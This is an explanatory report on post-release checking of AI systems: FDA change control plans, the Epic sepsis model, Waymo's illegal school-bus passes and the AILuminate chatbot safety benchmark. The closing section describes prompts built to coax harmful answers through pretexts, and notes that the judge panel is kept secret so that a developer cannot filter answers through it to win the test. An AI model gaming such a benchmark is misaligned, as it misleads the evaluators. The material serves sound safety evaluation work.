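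The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019 and issued final guidance in December 2024 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the plan's three parts (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Under such a plan, which is optional, the maker can update its software without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

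### What goes into a plan

One part of the plan lists the proposed changes. The FDA wants these to be few and specific, and wants to know how often the maker expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from new equipment, and improving performance for a group of patients for whom data were scarce. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

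Another part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, which are effectively thresholds. The remaining part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the maker will reduce those risks.

The manufacturer proposes the thresholds, as it does under ISO/IEC 24029, but here the FDA reviews them before the device goes on sale. If the maker of a cancer detector proposes to accept a 10-point drop in the share of tumours the device finds, the FDA can ask for a stricter limit. If they can't agree, the FDA may authorise the device without the plan.

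The FDA also wants each new version tested against both the original device and the version before it, which prevents a gradual decline. Suppose a program finds 90% of tumours and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower that to 80% without failing a test. If the maker also compared each version with the original, a second 2-point loss would fail, because the program would then be 4 points down.

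If an update misses its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted images. This rule on retesting is stricter than ISO's draft, which has no such condition, but it lets the maker decide whether the cause was unrelated.

### A new X-ray machine

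The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which can end up in a lung. The program moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its maker has validated it on certain X-ray machines and has a plan to retrain it for higher sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it catches) and extend it to other machines.

When a new X-ray machine comes on the market, the program's maker collects images from it, keeps the test images separate from the training images, and retrains the program. The maker must then show that the program's performance on the new machine is statistically equivalent to its performance on the old ones. If it succeeds, it updates the labelling, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

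The amount of work depends on what the plan counts as equivalent. Suppose the program catches 90% of misplaced tubes on the old machines, and the plan allows a difference of up to 5 percentage points either way. For the maker to have an 80% chance of passing a standard equivalence test when the machines really are equal, the number of misplaced tubes it needs from each type of machine is

n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

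If 2% of X-rays show a misplaced tube, the maker must collect about 31,000 X-rays from the new machine. With a margin of 10 points, it would need only a quarter as many. Makers therefore have a strong financial reason to ask for a wide margin, and no one outside the company can object except during the FDA's review of the plan.

If the maker used the same images to train the program to detect a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse), it would need a new submission because the plan doesn't mention this change. That would be true even if the program detected a pneumothorax as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. The same reasoning applies to the FDA's other hypothetical devices.

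| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity; more X-ray machines | Detecting a pneumothorax |
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin-lesion analyser for doctors | More smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
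| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

A maker who could change the reference standard after retraining could choose one that made the new version look good. That justifies the strictness in the last example, where the maker had planned the change and only the way of determining the right answers was different. When a maker departs from its plan, in most cases the device becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

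Like the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications, the plan covers only changes to the product, not changes in a hospital's patients or in how its staff take X-rays. The maker may name data drift as a trigger for retraining, an example the FDA gives, but the maker must measure drift to notice it.

### What the FDA asks for after approval

The FDA expects a manufacturer with an update plan to monitor safety and performance as it releases updates. The guidance lists questions for the manufacturer to answer in its protocol, including how often it will check, how it will notice a decline in one group of patients, and whether it will be able to return devices to the previous version. Another question concerns wrong diagnoses that are not serious enough to count as adverse events, which manufacturers have to report.

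These are only recommendations, and they contain no interval and no limit on how far performance may fall. Separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle has been a draft since January 2025. The FDA announced on 1 October 2026 that finalising it was among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

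In September 2025 the FDA published *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, a request for public comment on how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in use. The agency acknowledged that many of these devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked hospitals and manufacturers which measures they use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was not a policy proposal, and its questions suggest that it did not yet have a method it was ready to require.

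The FDA may nevertheless come to rely more on monitoring. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on devices that use generative AI, which can take open-ended questions and give different answers to the same question. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency may also assess these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, by testing them on benchmarks and then confirming their performance in the clinic.

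There is a case for this trade, because no fixed test can cover everything a patient might type. But it protects patients only if the monitoring works, and less than a year earlier the FDA was still asking how to do it. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers might also have to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a device is built. A supplier could update that model without the manufacturer changing anything. The FDA's paper is not guidance, and comments are open until 19 October 2026. Taylor reports that drafting advice on generative AI is another of the FDA's priorities for the coming year.

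### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a medical prediction model that performed worse in use than its developer claimed. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a limit the hospital sets. The first version reached hospitals as part of their records software, without FDA clearance.

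Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of them. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and about seven in eight of these alerts were false. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly,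 the group an alert could have helped most.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between hospitals, so even an accurate average would have been a poor guide to the model's performance at a particular hospital.

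*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) discusses what may have gone wrong. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of that suspicion and then appear to have predicted the diagnosis. Other possible causes were non-clinical outcome labels and poor transfer between hospitals.

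Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses these criticisms, and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and Currey's team tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients. The old version ran silently on the same visits. To compare hospitals, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

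| Version and source of the figures | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Epic | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| First version, Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | 12% |
| First version, four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second version, Epic | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Second version, four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, and this time Epic's own figures are accurate, but it still needs a lot of local checking. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed far more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. Tuning the model at each hospital increases this need in one respect, because each hospital then has its own version, and test results for one are less informative about the others. The FDA calls such changes "local adaptations" in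 its guidance and asks makers with a plan to explain what would justify them.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count those cases as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there.

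The results look worse again if one judges every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospitalisation counted once, but 0.62 when each score counted. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The figures differ because a patient may have hundreds of scores, and a single high one can make the whole stay count as correctly predicted, even if it comes days before the sepsis. A hospital deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list can use the first figure, but a nurse who has to answer every alert will experience something closer to the second.

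Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but Wong and Currey's team found that most of those remaining were still false. They recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. This is good advice for a large hospital, but a small one may have only 50 sepsis cases a year. If the model catches 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 46% to 74%, so the hospital could easily miss a drop from 60% to 50%.

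### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls are one possible way to identify devices whose performance has declined. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) searched for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (about 6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and many of the recalled devices had reached the market without reported clinical validation.

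The high number of early recalls suggests that some faults were present at release and that better testing might have caught them. But the FDA authorised many of these devices recently, and a device that has been on sale for a year can't yet have been recalled in its third year. As the devices age, early recalls will therefore make up a smaller share of all recalls, and the 6% will grow. A recall may also have nothing to do with the AI, as when a device has a faulty cable or a mistake in its instructions. In the United States, a recall often just means that the maker corrects the product where it is, for instance with a software update.

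A more basic difficulty is that someone has to notice a fault before there can be a recall. Adverse-event reports should help, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined such reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is inadequate for judging their safety. Reporting works best when a single patient is harmed and the device is an obvious possible cause. If a program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, each additional missed tumour looks like the occasional misses that happened before. The decline is visible only in the total number of misses, whereas people file reports about individual cases.

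Few recalls could therefore mean that the devices are reliable or that nobody is measuring them. Recall data can't distinguish the two.

### When treatment changes the measurement

Monitoring is fairly simple when hospitals soon learn the right answer for each patient. A radiologist reads the feeding-tube X-ray within hours, for example, and the hospital can compare that reading with the program's. But a program that reads breast scans may clear a woman whose tumour is found only at her next screening, two years later. If the program began to fail when the clinic bought a new scanner, it could go on failing for most of two years before the clinic learned of the problem from the missed tumours.

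The outcome of sepsis is known quickly, but an alert can change it. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is developing sepsis, and doctors give antibiotics that stop the infection before it damages any organs. The patient never meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. To label cases automatically, Wong and Currey's team counted patients as having sepsis if they had organ dysfunction, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, that patient counts as a sepsis case that the model predicted. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, and that the problem has no standard solution.

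A hypothetical example illustrates how large these effects can be. Suppose that 100 patients in a hospital would develop sepsis without alerts. The model raises alerts for 150 patients, including 60 of the 100. Treatment after an alert might prevent half of those 60 cases, and alerts might also cause 10 other patients to be labelled as septic.

| What the alerts change | Alerts that look correct | Sensitivity that the records show |
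|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Treatment prevents 30 cases | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Ten extra patients get the label | 70 of 150 (47%) | 70 of 110 (64%) |
| Both | 40 of 150 (27%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The model is equally good in every row. If treatment prevented all 60 cases of sepsis, every alert would look false, and a hospital might switch off a model that had helped prevent them. A recall threshold based on measured accuracy could also cause a good device to be recalled, or leave a bad one in use because its alerts lead to diagnoses that seem to confirm them.

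A version retrained on such records could learn that patients with these early signs usually turn out fine, even though the alerts were the reason they did. It would then stop warning about them. This resembles the feedback loop that the AI Act requires providers to guard against. A change control plan could allow the update if the maker tested it on the same distorted records.

### Remedies and their limits

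Hospitals can watch the overall rate of sepsis for signs that a model has altered the outcomes. Wong and Currey's team took some reassurance from finding no significant change after the second version arrived. This reassurance is weak because the old version had already been raising alerts, so the comparison doesn't show what the rate would be without alerts. Prevented cases and extra labels could also cancel out. In the invented example, 30 of each would leave the total at 100.

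Another approach is to count only the scores that came before clinicians first acted. When Wong and Currey's team moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the second version does more than reflect doctors' suspicions, but the analysis still leaves out the cases that treatment prevented.

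Running a model silently avoids both distortions, because nobody sees its alerts. This works well before a model's first release. Once staff depend on the alerts, turning them off may put patients at risk, so the four health systems couldn't run both versions silently. They ran only the old one that way, which may have biased the comparison. The new version's alerts could prompt tests and treatment in the patients it flagged, and this could change the labels in its favour or against it. The old version's unseen alerts had no such effect.

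A hospital could instead withhold alerts from a small random group of patients and measure accuracy on them alone. This gives the least biased estimate, but an ethics committee would have to accept that some patients might go without a useful warning. The case for it is strongest when most alerts are false and nobody knows whether they help. Data would also accumulate slowly, because a hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year that withheld alerts from 5% of patients would have only two or three cases a year in the group.

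Doctors can also review a sample of records by hand and judge whether each patient was developing sepsis when the alert came. Wong and Currey's team call manual review the criterion standard. A careful reviewer may recognise sepsis that antibiotics stopped early, though sometimes the signs will be too faint to tell. Reviewers' time is also expensive.

The easiest option is to monitor the inputs and the scores, which catches sudden changes early, without waiting for diagnoses or outcomes. If the share of patients above the alert limit doubles in the week after a laboratory changes its equipment, someone should investigate. However, the inputs can shift harmlessly, and accuracy can decline while they look the same, for example when a new strain of bacteria makes the same symptoms more dangerous. A change in the inputs is therefore a good reason to start a manual review, but a poor basis on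 its own for deciding whether a device has passed or failed.

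## Automated vehicles and monitoring in service

Mistakes by automated vehicles are easier to confirm than mistakes by a sepsis alert. A collision leaves damage, and video can show a car passing a stopped school bus, whereas a hospital may never learn whether an alert was right, because treatment changes the outcome. But deaths on the road are very rare, at about one for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a developer could test a car for years without learning whether it is more or less deadly than a human driver.

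### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. It assumes that every mile carries the same small, independent chance of a death, so the 3/n rule applies with miles in place of trials. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

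That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
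| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated all these figures at 95% confidence. If the cars' fatality rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, the required distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

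The human benchmark is less certain than it appears in the formula. It includes motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, and it has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73. Kalra and Paddock were also considering cars that can drive anywhere, but a robotaxi that stays within mapped parts of a few cities needs a benchmark for those streets.

At the time of the study, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, passed 100 million in July 2025, according to Government Technology, which is still just over a third of 275 million. Even with no deaths, 100 million miles would only rule out death rates above about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate for human drivers. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a one in three chance of driving that far without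 a death.

Showing that robotaxis reduce injuries takes far fewer miles than showing that they reduce deaths. If they halve the injury rate, about 25 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing it, compared with about 1.8 billion miles if they halve the death rate.

Larger fleets will gather evidence faster. Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 vehicles, according to October 2026 reports linked in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At Kalra and Paddock's pace, that fleet could cover 275 million miles in 23 days. But a company gets a fleet of that size by selling rides, so the evidence comes after release.

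Evidence from road driving may also go out of date before it is complete. Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in late 2025, and even driving around the clock they would have needed five months to cover 275 million miles. The software that caused the school-bus violations was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it.

### Standards that ask for an argument

Driving alone cannot show before release that an automated vehicle is safe, so standards call for other kinds of evidence. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, and for indicators that the maker tracks once the vehicles are in use. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

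In a safety case, the maker might claim that its car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus has switched off its red lights and folded in its stop arm. The evidence might include simulations, closed-track trials and road recordings. A suitable indicator would be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, and the maker would also need to set a threshold for it.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, approved similar rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two texts is a UN Regulation under which authorities approve cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)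 explains. It therefore doesn't bind American manufacturers unless the United States writes it into domestic rules. The transport organisation ERTICO expected the UN Regulation to enter into force about a month after its adoption (*UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*).

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. It must also monitor the vehicles in use and report on their performance, according to UN News (2026). Simulators must meet separate credibility criteria, which is sensible because a simulator that treated wet roads as dry would overstate how safely a car drives in the rain.

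The manufacturer must test its system virtually, on a track and on real roads, and demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. That approach suits a product that changes often and meets situations nobody listed in advance. It also relies heavily on the judgment of whoever assesses the safety case, and two authorities could disagree about what risk is unreasonable. The group was still drafting guidance in May, when a document on GlobalAutoRegs listed subjects for further work, including "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of monitoring.

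### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo didn't need a federal agency to approve each software release. For a significant update, a medical-device maker needs either an authorised change plan or a new application. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects once vehicles are on the road.

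A standing order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The process moved quickly after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

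A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses on 17 October 2025, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

The fault came from two features that each had a reasonable purpose. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. This is Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

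The feature for priority vehicles already existed and hadn't caused this behaviour before. The new predictions were dangerous only when combined with that feature, so a test of the predictions alone could have missed the fault. The recall report doesn't describe what Waymo tested before the August release.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the software went into wide use. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated the rising number of such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and updated all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

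The public found out in other ways, including a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, which an Atlanta television station broadcast in September (Michigan Public, 2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district had cameras on its buses that recorded vehicles passing the stop arm. It sent Waymo a letter listing 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving when pupils travel. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

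Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It owned all of them and had already installed the new software, so the recall was mostly a formal record of a defect that Waymo said it had corrected.

### Whether the fix worked

The violations continued after the last update. Two weeks later, on 1 December, another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The recall report, which Waymo filed nine days after that, lists only citations up to 14 November. Waymo may have attributed the December violation to a different cause.

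| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes recorded by early December 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes recorded by late January 2026 | 23 |
| Atlanta schools | Illegal passes between May 2025 and late January 2026 | 9 |

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives the January figures. A later Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal, gives a figure of six for Atlanta. The totals differ partly because Waymo counted citations with a particular cause, while the schools counted every pass they knew about. Regulators need the schools' kind of count to judge whether children are at risk, though an engineer checking whether one repair worked needs Waymo's.

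A case from 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules. A test of the driving software alone would have counted the stop as a success. Verification also needs to cover the person who answers the query, what that person can see, and how the car responds to a wrong answer.

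On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to determine whether the fix was adequate. It said that "a majority" of the school bus incidents had occurred after the date of the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is not public.

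A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't show whether the cars improved, because the periods before and after it differ so much in length. Cars with the fault were in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the recall query. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next 12, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. The number of cars and the school holidays would also affect the comparison. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period, which Waymo should be able to supply from its logs.

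The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes a Waymo statement that the company has "received no citations since March 2026". That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. Vehicles also encounter fewer school buses when schools close for the summer.

### How long a fix takes to check

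Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station in January that the company's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the figure is 3,000, the cars had 21,000 encounters in the roughly seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or one citation per 1,750 encounters.

By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need 5,250 encounters without a violation to show that its new software was better than one violation in 1,750 encounters, which would take less than two weeks. Showing that it was ten times better would take 52,500 such encounters, or about four months. The true rate before the fix was probably higher, because many buses have no camera, and a higher rate would shorten both periods. Austin recorded another violation after only two weeks.

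Counting illegal passes is far more practical than counting deaths. A company can set a threshold for illegal passes, measure the rate every week, and withdraw a release that exceeds it. Tracking this rare but visible mistake also gives early warning of the collisions it might cause, although nobody knows how many illegal passes occur for each child struck.

The threshold is hard to choose. Texas law requires every driver to stop, so the legal limit is zero violations. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers break this rule before deciding on the recall, and the company said in December that the fix had made its cars better than people in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop on 12 January. But human drivers seem to be a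 low standard, and a company can correct its whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

Waymo could also have narrowed the domain of use while it worked on the problem, as it did for two other faults in 2026. When its cars were at risk of driving into floodwater, it tightened the limits on operating in bad weather and updated its maps until it had a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Austin had asked for a similar restriction at school travel times, and Waymo refused. Waymo presumably treated the school buses differently because it believed the software was already fixed, but that was hard to justify after the district recorded more violations.

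### What crash rates leave out

Waymo usually defends its safety record with crash rates. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

A ratio like this can rest on very few crashes. If Waymo had 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had 36 over the same distance, the ratio would be 12. But the 95% confidence interval for 3 events runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 4, which would still be an excellent result, to nearly 60.

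If the robotaxis avoid bad weather or difficult roads, comparing them with all human drivers overstates their relative safety. Unreported crashes can have the opposite effect, because a robotaxi company has to report its own crashes but many human crashes go unrecorded. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that American records miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries. An outside assessor would have to match the roads and conditions and correct for the missing human crashes before accepting the factor of twelve.

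An early comparison by Virginia Tech researchers, which Kalra and Paddock describe, found that Google's fleet might have fewer crashes that damaged only property, but the fleet had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. Waymo has now driven enough miles for a serious comparison of injuries.

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers by simulating individual crashes. In Santa Monica, one of its cars braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. But the comparison puts the human driver "in this same situation", and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant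 to behave around schools, including their speed, which seems a more useful question.

Waymo's crash statistics could be accurate and still not show that its cars were illegally passing school buses, because none of the violations in the recall report caused a collision. The crash rate might not have changed until a car hit a child.

### Logs, owners and outside cameras

Ongoing verification is easier for a robotaxi fleet than for most AI systems. Waymo knows which software each car is running, so it can compare releases and replace a bad release within days. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, runs in hundreds of hospitals that have tuned it differently. Traffic law also defines violations that a computer or a reviewer can look for in the logs, such as moving while a school bus's stop arm is out.

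However, the company under investigation also owns the logs. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA had to ask Waymo for information about similar incidents (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The Austin school district could contradict Waymo's account of the fix only because it had its own cameras. A district without cameras would have had to rely on what bus drivers happened to notice.

Outside investigation is also slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expects the transportation board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo will probably have released new software many times by then, so the findings on the old version may have little relevance to the cars then on the road, though the report's recommendations on remote assistance could still apply.

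Logs are least useful for events nobody has thought to define. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, dead traffic lights caused Waymo's cars to freeze and block other vehicles. A stationary car is safe by most measures of driving, so an indicator based on collisions or traffic violations could have stayed normal that evening while the cars held up an ambulance.

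## A shared benchmark for chat models, AILuminate

No rule comparable to traffic law defines when a chatbot's answer is harmful, so anyone who wants to test a chatbot has to write one first. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies, universities and other organisations, wrote such a rule for AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer when a user tries to get one. MLCommons grew out of a group that compared the speed of machine-learning computers. Its partner on AILuminate is the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

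### Twelve kinds of harmful answer

Version 1.0 of *AILuminate* covers twelve hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Five can lead to physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five usually don't: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so a company can leave them out if they don't matter for its product.

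The rules apply to the chatbot's answer, not the user's question. A chatbot may write a scene in which one bank robber encourages another, but it may not encourage the user to rob a bank. It may repeat general information that a search engine would return, but it may not turn that information into a plan for a crime.

Version 1.0 has 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. Each half contains 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and the rest imitate a user who knows a little about chatbot safeguards and offers a pretext. Neither is an expert attacker. Each test is a single question and answer, so the benchmark misses harm that develops over a long conversation.

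All the prompts invite a harmful answer, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade. Testing whether a chatbot also refuses harmless requests requires a different benchmark, such as XSTest.

### From a prompt to a grade

Suppose someone at one of the three suppliers that MLCommons hired writes the prompt "I feel fine, so can I stop taking my blood-pressure tablets?" to test for the hazard of specialised advice. The supplier records which kind of user the prompt imitates and whether a language model helped write it. Fifteen volunteers check samples of 30 to 50 prompts each for realism. A random draw then puts the prompt in the official set.

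MLCommons' software sends the prompt to the chatbot and passes the answer to a panel of language models that act as judges. Some judges are general models with detailed instructions. Others had extra training on answers that people had labelled, with each label decided by a majority vote of three raters.

Each judge gives a probability that the answer is safe and a probability that it is unsafe. MLCommons measures the judge's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

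H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

where the sum covers the two classes, safe and unsafe. A judge that gives each class 50% has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum, while a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.20. By adjusting a cut-off on this number, MLCommons can make a judge more cautious or less. It then combines the verdicts by a rule that it keeps secret, along with the identity of the judges. Otherwise a developer could put the same panel inside its chatbot to filter the answers, and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

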